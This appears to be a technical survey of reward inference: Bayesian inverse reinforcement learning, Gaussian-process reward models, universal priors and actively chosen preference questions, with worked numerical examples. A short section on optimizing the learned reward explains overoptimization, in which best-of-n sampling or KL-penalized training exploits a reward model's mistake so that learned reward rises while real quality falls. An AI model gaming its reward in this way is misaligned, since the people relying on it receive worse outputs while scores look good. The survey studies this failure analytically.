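# Gaussian-process and neural reward models as substitutes for a universal prior over objectives

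## Inferring a reward function and choosing a prior

A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, trajectory, or language model response according to how good it is. Engineers often cannot write this function down, because it involves trade-offs, such as speed against safety in driving, that people can judge but not specify. Instead, they infer it from what people do or choose. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into behavioural cloning, which copies the behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which recovers the objective behind it.

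Inferring a reward function requires a set of candidate functions, called the hypothesis class, and a prior, which weights them before any data arrive. The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis positive weight, with more weight for hypotheses that have shorter programs. No computer can evaluate it, so practitioners use flexible classes of functions instead, chiefly Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions, in which a chosen measure of similarity between inputs controls how closely their outputs agree) and large neural networks trained on human comparisons. How well these substitute for a universal prior depends on which reward functions they favour before any data arrive and on what happens when a system maximises the learned reward.

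### Policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Behaviour alone never determines the reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any demonstration.

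Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep all the candidates and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

Here D stands for the demonstrations and P(R) for the prior. P(D | R) is the observation model, or likelihood: the probability that a person with reward function R would behave as the demonstrations show. Their own observation model works action by action,

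P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q\*(s, a, R)),

where Q\* is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random and the data carry no information about R.

Ramachandran and Amir chose the prior to fit the problem. Their reward function assigns one number to each state. They suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states hardly matter, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning problems with a few valuable goal states. For adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they used the Ising model from statistical physics to tie each state's reward to those of its neighbours. They also showed that an earlier IRL algorithm by Ng and Russell returns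 the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, provided that the expert acts optimally and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. So a method's design can imply a prior that nobody wrote down.

A system that has inferred a posterior over reward functions still has to choose a policy. Because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir could prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean, which is the average reward function weighted by posterior probability. The spread of the posterior therefore doesn't affect the choice. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection by Choi and Kim, who showed that the optimal policy for the posterior mean can be inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, because the average includes possibly infinitely many reward functions that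 contradict the demonstrations. The two results are compatible, since the theorem concerns expected loss if the posterior is right. How much weight the contradicting reward functions keep depends on the prior and on α.

### Two observation models

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole paths and not to single actions. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

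P(ζ | R) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy: of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, this one commits itself to nothing further. When actions have random outcomes the exact distribution is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues then used an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

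Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference from the action-by-action model with a trip from A to B that has three equally good routes, two of which share a first stretch. The path model gives each route probability 1/3. The action model gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because they split the probability of their shared first action. They also tested both models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The path model's most likely route matched the driver's route over 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a rule that predicts the fastest route. The gain from changing the observation model is modest, though they report it as statistically significant.

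The other common observation model applies to comparisons. A person sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of picking A the logistic function of the reward difference:

P(A over B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the maximum-entropy formula for a choice between two options. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the zero point, however many there are. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original Bayesian method has to solve a new planning problem for each of the thousands of candidate rewards it tries, and that a likelihood over pairwise preferences greatly reduces this computation if preference data are available.

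Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, and they have equal prior weight. A person is shown a short answer and a long answer to the same question, and picks the short one.

| Candidate | Reward, short | Reward, long | Prior | Probability of picking short | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| R₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.234 |

The posterior probability of R₁ is (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.269) ≈ 0.77. The posterior mean reward is 1.53 for the short answer and 0.23 for the long one. Whatever the prior, one such choice multiplies the odds on R₁ by the ratio of the two likelihoods, about 3.3.

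### Why hand-picked features can miss the truth

When there are many states, learning a separate reward for each is infeasible, so early IRL methods restricted the class of reward functions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s), in which only the weights are unknown. Ziebart and colleagues did the same, using 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns as features. The prior is then over a small number of weights, and every reward function that isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features has probability zero.

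It takes very little to fall outside. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tested their method on a grid world of coloured objects. A cell is good if it lies near an object of colour 1 and also near one of colour 2, bad if it lies near colour 1 only, and neutral otherwise. Call these rewards +1, −1 and 0. Any weighted sum of the two features "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" must satisfy

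R(both) + R(neither) = R(only 1) + R(only 2),

because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Here the left side is +1 and the right side is −1. More demonstrations cannot close that gap. An engineer could add a third feature, "near both", but only by already knowing that the combination matters, and with dozens of features the number of possible combinations soon outgrows anyone's ability to list them. Chan and van der Schaar make the same complaint about the linear class: it is very restrictive, and it presupposes carefully crafted features.

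### What a universal prior would promise

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to put every computable hypothesis into the class at once. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, builds the prior from two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, so each hypothesis gets a weight above zero. Occam's razor prefers simple explanations, so the weight falls with complexity. Hutter measures complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis on a fixed universal computer, and sets

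w(R) = 2^(−K(R)).

He writes about predicting sequences of observations, but the formula also applies to human objectives, since a computable reward function is a program that takes a description of a state and outputs a number. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) proposes roughly this kind of prior over utility functions, one that represents the intrinsic plausibility of a goal and takes its complexity into account. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues from the Church–Turing thesis that the class of computable measures is large enough to cover essentially any conceivable natural environment.

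A universal prior is attractive because it guarantees the true hypothesis a minimum weight, which limits the learner's loss. A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the weighted average of all its hypotheses' predictions. The probability that the mixture gives to any data is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(R) times the probability under the true hypothesis R, so the sum is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total prediction loss can exceed the loss of somebody who knew R from the start by at most −log w(R). *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof, and the bound holds for every sequence of data, of any length. With universal weights, the bound is K(R) bits. If a person's reward function has a 1,000-bit program, the excess loss over a lifetime of comparisons is at most 1,000 bits, the same as the loss from guessing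 1,000 fair coin flips.

The bound covers predictions of choices that people actually make. It doesn't limit the error for options that nobody has compared, and an optimizer may search among those. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior over environments, has a related weakness. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs two universal priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't try, so it can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

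The universal prior is also uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for a hypothesis would require running all the shorter candidates, some of which never halt, and no general procedure can identify those. K, the length of the shortest program, can therefore be approximated from above but not computed in general. An argument that Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam shows that any computable predictor of binary outcomes also fails on some computable sequence. To construct such a sequence, one computes the predictor's two probabilities at each step and makes the next outcome one to which it gave no more than 50%. The predictor never converges on this sequence. The same construction works against any computable learner of rewards. If each question involves two new options, some computable reward function always ranks higher the option to which the learner gave no more than even odds.

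Solomonoff's successors enlarged the class to hypotheses that a computer can only approximate from below. Sterkenburg shows that this helps less than it seems to, because the predictions then converge only in the limit, with no way to tell how close they are. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer shifts all program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so a designer can build a universal machine on which any chosen reward function has a very short program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects the two problems. Priors from different machines converge with more data, which addresses the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary. Computable approximations address the objection that the prior can't be used in practice, but they lose the universal convergence that the first reply relies on.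 Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which leaves the universal prior as a standard of comparison at best.

Most practitioners chose flexible reward classes because they fit better, not to approximate a universal prior. Levine and colleagues said they replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process because linear methods cannot capture a reward that is not linear in the features. Chan and van der Schaar wanted Bayesian IRL to work in large environments without repeated planning. They used a neural network to represent the posterior and adopted a Gaussian-process prior "for simplicity". The interpretation of such models as approximations to a universal prior comes mostly from deep learning theorists, as in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Sterkenburg doubts one popular version of it, which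 attributes reliable prediction to a preference for simplicity. Solomonoff's predictor is provably reliable because it gives every hypothesis in the class some minimum share of weight, and he sees no clear contribution from simplicity beyond that. A reward model's preference for simple functions is therefore weak evidence of universality. Assessing universality would require knowing how little weight the prior might give the true reward function.

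### Three ways for the inference to fail

The true reward function may lie outside the support of the prior. Support needs a careful definition when there are infinitely many candidates, because a continuous prior can give each single function probability zero and still be usable. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) defines the prior as a probability measure on sets of reward functions, and in those terms a function belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. Hutter's example of black ravens illustrates this with a uniform prior on the fraction of ravens that are black. After 500 observations of black ravens, the hypothesis "at least 99% are black" has a probability of about 99.3%, but "exactly 100%" still has probability zero and always will. If the true function is in the support, a learner can get arbitrarily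 close to it, which is enough for most purposes. The coloured-object reward is outside the support of a prior over linear functions. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explicitly makes the usual assumption that the true reward function belongs to the chosen space. If that assumption is false, the posterior concentrates more and more on some wrong function.

The true reward function may also be inside the prior's support but have very little weight. In the example of the short and long answers, if R₁ has a prior of 1% instead of 50%, its posterior is about 3% after one choice of the short answer, and it takes four such choices in a row to bring it above one half. With a prior of 2^(−100), it takes 59. These numbers are small because the number of choices needed grows only linearly as the prior weight falls exponentially, but they assume that the two candidates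 disagree on every question. If the questions cover only situations in which both functions agree, the posterior odds remain equal to the prior odds.

Finally, the observation model may be wrong. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Bayesian framework as flexible because each model of the expert produces a different likelihood. But a wrong likelihood can lead the learner to the wrong rewards. If a driver takes each of the three equally good routes a third of the time, and the learner assumes the action-by-action model with α = 1, the model predicts that the driver will take the separate route half the time. To account for a third, the learner must infer that this route is worse than the others by ln 2, about 0.69 units of reward. More data only make the learner more confident in this error, even though the hypothesis class contains the true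 rewards.

A universal prior over rewards would fix the first of these failures for every computable objective and bound the second, but it would not correct a wrong observation model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simplicity is not enough to infer the observation model too. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the reward difference by a factor β for how reliably people choose what they prefer. Then (β, R) and (−β, −R) give exactly the same probability to every choice, though the first describes a person who tends to pick what is good for them and the second a person who wants the opposite and reliably errs. A simplicity prior barely distinguishes the two, because a minus sign adds hardly anything to the length of a program. Researchers exclude the second reading by fixing β above zero, which is a sensible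 assumption about people but does not come from the data.

### Optimizing the learned reward

None of these errors does much harm while the learned reward sits unused. The trouble starts when a system selects for it, and there are two standard ways of doing so. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed starting policy π₀ (for a language model, the model as it stood before) produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty on moving too far from the start. The objective to maximize is

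E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response drawn from the new policy π, and β is now the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), so each response keeps its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward. For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

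If the starting policy produces a bad response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 units above all the others, which it rates equally, then best-of-16 returns the bad response in 1.6% of cases and best-of-1,000 in 63%. Under the KL-penalized optimum, its probability is 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. The reward model's mistake is the same in all four cases, which differ only in optimization pressure. The mistake would barely affect accuracy measured on samples from the starting policy. Past some level of pressure, the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

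## Learning a Gaussian-process reward from demonstrations and comparisons

A Gaussian process (GP) can represent rewards that depend on combinations of features, like the one in the coloured-object grid, without an engineer having to list the combinations. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. Practitioners usually set the mean function to zero, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

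A common kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), makes the covariance fall with distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ ‖x − x′‖²)

The kernel determines how quickly the effect of an observation fades with distance. Suppose every reward has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and we then learn that one state has a reward of 2. At a distance of 1 from that state, the correlation is 0.61, so the expected reward rises to 1.2 and the variance falls to 0.63. At a distance of 3, the correlation is 0.01, so the expected reward and variance barely change.

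Demonstrations and comparisons give only indirect evidence of people's rewards, so the learner needs an observation model that relates rewards to actions and choices. The exact formulas of GP regression would apply if people reported their rewards directly, but combining an observation model of this kind with a GP prior generally gives a non-Gaussian posterior. Methods for learning GP rewards differ mainly in how they approximate this posterior.

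### Fitting a reward function to demonstrations

Levine and colleagues call their algorithm GPIRL, for Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning. Its inputs are a Markov decision process without a reward function, some demonstrated paths, and a list of features for every state.

1. Before the optimization starts, the algorithm fixes a set of n inducing points, which are positions in feature space. It takes the features of every state that the demonstrations visit and adds random states until it reaches a chosen total. The rewards at these points form a vector u, which the algorithm has to find.
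2. The kernel has an overall variance β and one relevance weight λₖ for each feature: k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β · exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²). If λₖ is near zero, states that differ only in feature k must have nearly the same reward. A large λₖ lets the reward change quickly along that feature.
3. The GP's mean extends the rewards from the inducing points to all states: r = K_ru · K_uu⁻¹ · u. Here K_uu contains the kernel's values between pairs of inducing points, and K_ru those between states and inducing points.
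4. The algorithm solves the decision process for r and computes the probability of the demonstrations. It uses the maximum-entropy observation model, now in the form P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a softened maximum over the actions.
5. It computes the gradient of the objective, adjusts u, β and the weights λ together with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimizer, and returns to step 2.

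The objective to maximize is, apart from a constant,

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log |K_uu| + log P(λ, β).

The first term measures the fit to the demonstrations. The next two together give the log-density of u under the GP, and the last is a prior on the kernel's hyperparameters.

Step 3 uses an approximation. Even with u fixed, a GP allows many reward functions that agree at the inducing points but differ elsewhere. An exact treatment would average the probability of the demonstrations over all of them, but this average has no closed form. Levine and colleagues instead assume that the GP has zero variance away from the inducing points, which leaves only the mean function. They consider this appropriate because GPIRL would also use the mean to predict rewards in a new environment. The result is a single best guess for the rewards and the kernel, although the method began with a distribution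 over functions.

Inducing points save computation. Each iteration has to build and invert K_uu, and the inversion takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of inducing points. Using all 1,024 states of a 32 × 32 grid would make the inversion take about a thousand times as long as using 100. With n fixed, the time needed to extend the rewards to all states grows only linearly with the number of states. In principle, n need only match the complexity of the reward function, so two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. In practice, the points have to cover the feature space reasonably well because nobody knows beforehand where those regions are.

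### Simplicity against fit

An example with two inducing points shows what the GP terms do. In it, β is 10, and the rewards at the two points are either equal or opposite. The table gives the sum −½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log |K_uu| for two correlations between the points.

| Rewards at the two points | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| 3 and −3 | −3.2 | −10.5 |

If equal rewards explain the demonstrations well enough, the objective is higher by 1.3 when the kernel treats the two points as alike. If explaining the demonstrations requires opposite rewards, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the objective by 7.3, and the optimizer can avoid this penalty by raising the weight of a feature that separates the points. With the correlation held at 0.9, opposite rewards give a higher objective only if they make the demonstrations about 5,000 times more probable than equal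 rewards do. GPIRL learns which features matter through this trade-off, and a feature's weight stays low when the demonstrations provide little evidence about it.

Without the hyperparameter prior, the objective has no finite maximum. As two inducing points approach perfect correlation, the determinant |K_uu| goes to zero and −½ log |K_uu| goes to infinity. Ordinary GP regression avoids this because its outputs are fixed measurements, which are generally inconsistent with perfect correlation. In GPIRL the vector u is free, so it can shrink to zero at the same time and keep the other GP term finite. The optimizer would then treat every feature as irrelevant and set every reward to zero. The demonstrations can't prevent this, because a zero reward makes all actions equally likely and so gives the demonstrations a low but finite log-probability.

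Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They add a small amount of assumed noise to the positions of the inducing points, which keeps the matrix invertible as long as at least one feature has some weight. They also add the term −½ tr(K_uu⁻²) to the hyperparameter prior. This penalty grows much faster than the logarithm as the matrix approaches singularity. In the two-point example, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 1.1 through the determinant but subtracts 49.5 through the penalty. A second penalty, −Σₖ log(λₖ + 1), pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and they chose this form because it gave the best results. It expresses a belief that few features matter to the person, whereas the first penalty is there only to keep the optimization from collapsing.

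The objective can still have several local maxima when the algorithm learns the kernel along with the rewards. Levine and colleagues therefore run the optimization from a few random starting points. They found this necessary with a warped kernel, which stretches part of a feature's range to represent abrupt changes in reward.

### Objectworld and highway driving

The main test was objectworld, the grid of coloured objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The reward depends on whether a cell is within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2. Inner colours and any further outer colours are distractors. The learner is given the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, or yes-or-no features derived from these distances. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction other than the one chosen. Each demonstration is 8 steps long.

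Levine and colleagues scored a learned reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much less true reward that policy earns than the best possible one. They tested it on the grid where the algorithm had learned and on 4 new random grids, and repeated each test 8 times. Given about 16 or more demonstrations on 32 × 32 grids with two colours, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward, including on the new grids. With 32 demonstrations, they still did so when the number of colours rose to 12, which gives 24 distances, only two of which matter.

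The maximum-entropy method with linear rewards improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than the Gaussian-process method, even with a prior that favours setting most weights to zero. So did FIRL, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that constructs its own features. FIRL assumes that the expert acts optimally, and in their example it learned an overly complicated reward to account for the expert's random mistakes.

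These demonstrations came from the same noisy policy that GPIRL assumes, so objectworld tests the class of reward functions, not the observation model. In the highway task, a car on a three-lane road can drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. It should go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the traffic's speed when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. As in objectworld, the reward depends on a combination of features, here speed and distance from the police. With synthetic demonstrations and binary features, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the road where it had learned, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had learned rewards that relied on the wrong features but still produced reasonable driving on the original road.

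Levine and colleagues then used up to 16 demonstrations by people, and GPIRL did about as well as with synthetic ones. They take this as a sign that the observation model describes human mistakes reasonably well. However, the people were trying to carry out a policy that the experimenters had specified, with an objective that the chosen features could express. No one can assume that the features could also express the objective of a driver on an ordinary road.

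Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks also favoured GPIRL, because they picked tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They would expect the linear method to perform about as well where an engineer already knows features that add up to the true reward.

### Continuous control and the missing uncertainty

Because GPIRL solves the decision process for every candidate reward, it doesn't extend easily to problems with continuous states and many dimensions. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, kept the GP prior and replaced the likelihood. The new likelihood depends only on the slope and curvature of the total reward around each demonstrated path. A reward function scores well if small changes to the path would sharply lower the total. The demonstrator therefore only needs to be locally optimal, like a driver who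 takes every turn well on a route that is longer than necessary.

Their experiments also compared the GP and linear versions of the algorithm on a simulated robot-arm task, where the true reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits. The linear version could learn this reward when it was given 25 bump-shaped features that could add up to it. With only the position of the arm's tip as input, the GP version still succeeded, but none of the linear methods did. Where suitable linear features were available, though, the linear version needed fewer examples. A prior over a larger class of rewards spreads its weight more thinly, so the learner needs more data.

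Levine and Koltun also learned three driving styles from people's 13-second demonstrations in a simulator. No true reward exists for these styles, so they compared the resulting driving with held-out demonstrations.

| Style | Average speed, learned / human (km/h) | Time close behind other cars, learned / human (s) | Time close in front, learned / human (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
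| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

They describe the match as close, which is fair for the aggressive driver but less so for the tailgater, whose learned version drives 18 km/h slower and never gets in front of anyone. Similar statistics are also weaker evidence than a comparison with a known reward, because quite different reward functions could produce them.

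Both algorithms return one reward function and discard the GP's variance. Levine and colleagues noted in 2011 that a cautious policy could use this variance to avoid states where the reward is very uncertain, and that a learner could ask for more demonstrations in those states. Later work on Bayesian IRL has had trouble keeping the uncertainty at scale. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Chan and van der Schaar's scalable method ties its posterior over rewards to a single estimate of the optimal action values. This makes the posterior much too narrow, because it omits uncertainty about which policy is optimal.

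Their own method puts the distribution on those action values, Q\*, and derives the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ · E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor and s′ the next state. Going from Q\* to R takes one subtraction, while the opposite direction requires planning. A neural network gives each state and action a mean, a standard deviation and a position in a learned space, and an RBF kernel on those positions supplies the correlations. The correlations matter because adding a constant to the values of all actions in a state leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore say more about differences between values than about their level. The maximum in the formula is not Gaussian, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance.

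Bajgar and colleagues report strong results on gridworlds, the Lunar Lander game, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and describe their method as the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels. Training shapes the posterior only at states in the training data. Uncertainty is most useful at states the expert never visited, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding other trajectories, such as ones from the learner's own policy.

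### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. Comparisons ask for less, and they also spare the learner the planning. The standard GP treatment comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They place a GP prior on an unobserved value f(x) for each item and assume that a person perceives every value with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of preferring A to B is then

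P(A over B | f) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probit model. It resembles the Bradley–Terry model for close decisions but tolerates large mistakes less. With σ = 1 and a difference of 6, the probit model expects the wrong choice about once in 90,000 answers and the Bradley–Terry model about once in 400. One careless answer can therefore pull a probit-based reward much further.

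The posterior is a Gaussian prior multiplied by one factor Φ for every answer. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding its peak is a convex problem, so for a given kernel any local optimum is also global. They then apply the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak and matched to the posterior's curvature there.

Suppose that items A and B have independent prior values with mean 0 and variance 1, that σ is 1, and that a person picks A over B. The posterior peaks at +0.36 for A and −0.36 for B. The approximation gives the difference between their values a mean of 0.72 and a variance of 1.32, while the exact figures are 0.80 and 1.36. If a third item, C, has a prior correlation of 0.8 with A and 0 with B, its estimated value rises to 0.29 even though nobody has compared it with anything. The variance of the sum of A's and B's values stays at 2, because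 the comparison gives no information about their average.

Chu and Ghahramani choose the kernel settings and σ by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of all the answers after averaging over f. They do not need GPIRL's penalty against collapse, because the evidence is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas the density that GPIRL maximizes has no upper limit.

The computation their method needs grows with the cube of the number of distinct items and hardly depends on the number of comparisons. This helps because 200 items allow 19,900 different pairs. They tested the method on preferences derived from the numerical targets of five standard datasets, with 100 to 1,000 training pairs. It mispredicted between 12.1% and 17.8% of new pairs, against 13.3% to 20.4% for a support vector machine, and the improvement was statistically significant on three of the five datasets. Giving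 each feature its own relevance weight cut the error from 12.9% to 10.4% on Boston house prices, but raised it from 14.4% to 16.6% on the smallest dataset, which had 27 features and only 100 pairs. These five tests show that the method can recover an ordering, but they used no human judgements, so they do not show how well the probit model describes people.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, applied the same likelihood to demonstrations. They treated each observed action as preferred to the alternatives in that state, which gives a small preference graph, and compared actions by their long-run values. For a given policy these values are linear in the rewards, so finding the most probable reward remains a convex problem. In a gridworld, their method reached the teacher's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few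 demonstrations. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) aims to model, within one GP framework, both people who cannot tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

### Choosing the next question

An answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so it pays to choose the questions well. Chu and Ghahramani left this for future work. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, worked it out for robots. A person sees two trajectories and picks the better one, and the reward is a GP over a few trajectory features such as speed and distance to the nearest car. Comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the reward, so Bıyık and colleagues modify the RBF kernel to make the reward exactly zero at one arbitrary reference point. They use the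 probit model and the Laplace approximation, and then pick the question that maximizes

H(answer) − E_f[H(answer | f)],

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew the reward function, because the person's choices are noisy. A good question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person finds easy. The following examples use σ = 1.

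| Question | Difference in mean reward | Variance of the difference | Predicted probability of the first option | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical trajectories | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Two trajectories the learner knows little about | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A likely favourite against a likely loser | 3 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

A rule based only on how unpredictable the answers are would give the first two questions the same score, even though the first is nearly worthless because the person would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that comparing a trajectory with itself has the lowest possible score, zero. Some earlier criteria for choosing questions could select that comparison.

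The experiments simulated a car that another car cuts off and a robot that knocks a falling capsule into one of two baskets. The simulated users had random reward functions, either linear or quadratic in the features, and each experiment ran five times. With quadratic rewards, the GP learned better than a linear model trained on actively chosen questions, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run. With linear rewards, the linear model learned faster, but the GP caught up within the 200 questions. Choosing questions by information gain also led to faster learning than choosing them at random.

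Whether active questions outperform random ones depends on the trajectories used to measure accuracy. Most random trajectories are dull, with the car shuffling back and forth or the robot missing the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested on trajectories they had selected to differ from one another. They say that on a much larger test set, dominated by dull trajectories, random questions could look as good as active ones or better. The diverse test set is more relevant for a reward that a robot will maximize, because an optimizer searches for unusual trajectories.

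Ten people then taught a real robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot had no information about the targets' locations and learned a reward over two features, the speed and angle of its shot. Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random questions for testing. Finally, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the participant rated each shot from 1 to 9.

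| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, active questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear, active questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and the active GP was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The design put the linear model at a disadvantage, because the maximum of a linear reward always lies near a corner of the robot's range and several targets were in the middle. The methods in the lower two rows predicted choices equally well, but the shots that maximized their rewards received average ratings of 5.1 and 3.4. The accuracies are rough because there were only 50 test answers across all participants, and Bıyık and colleagues report no significance test for this pair. Still, the gap in ratings is what one would expect if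 accuracy on random pairs is a poor indicator of the quality of the maximum.

The robot learned from so few answers partly because two numbers were enough to describe a shot. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features because GP regression takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and they consider giving the GP the raw trajectory unrealistic in most cases. An engineer still has to choose the features, but no longer has to choose the formula that combines them.

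## What a Gaussian-process prior assumes about rewards

Once an engineer has chosen the features, the kernels in common use hardly restrict the formula that combines them. Such kernels are called universal. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) traces the idea to work by Steinwart in 2001 on when kernel methods reach the lowest possible error. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, give a definition that takes any closed and bounded region of the feature space, any continuous function f on it and any tolerance ε > 0. A kernel is universal if some finite sum

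c₁ · k(x, x₁) + … + cₙ · k(x, xₙ)

always stays within ε of f throughout the region. The reward function that GPIRL returns is a sum of this kind, with the xᵢ at its inducing points.

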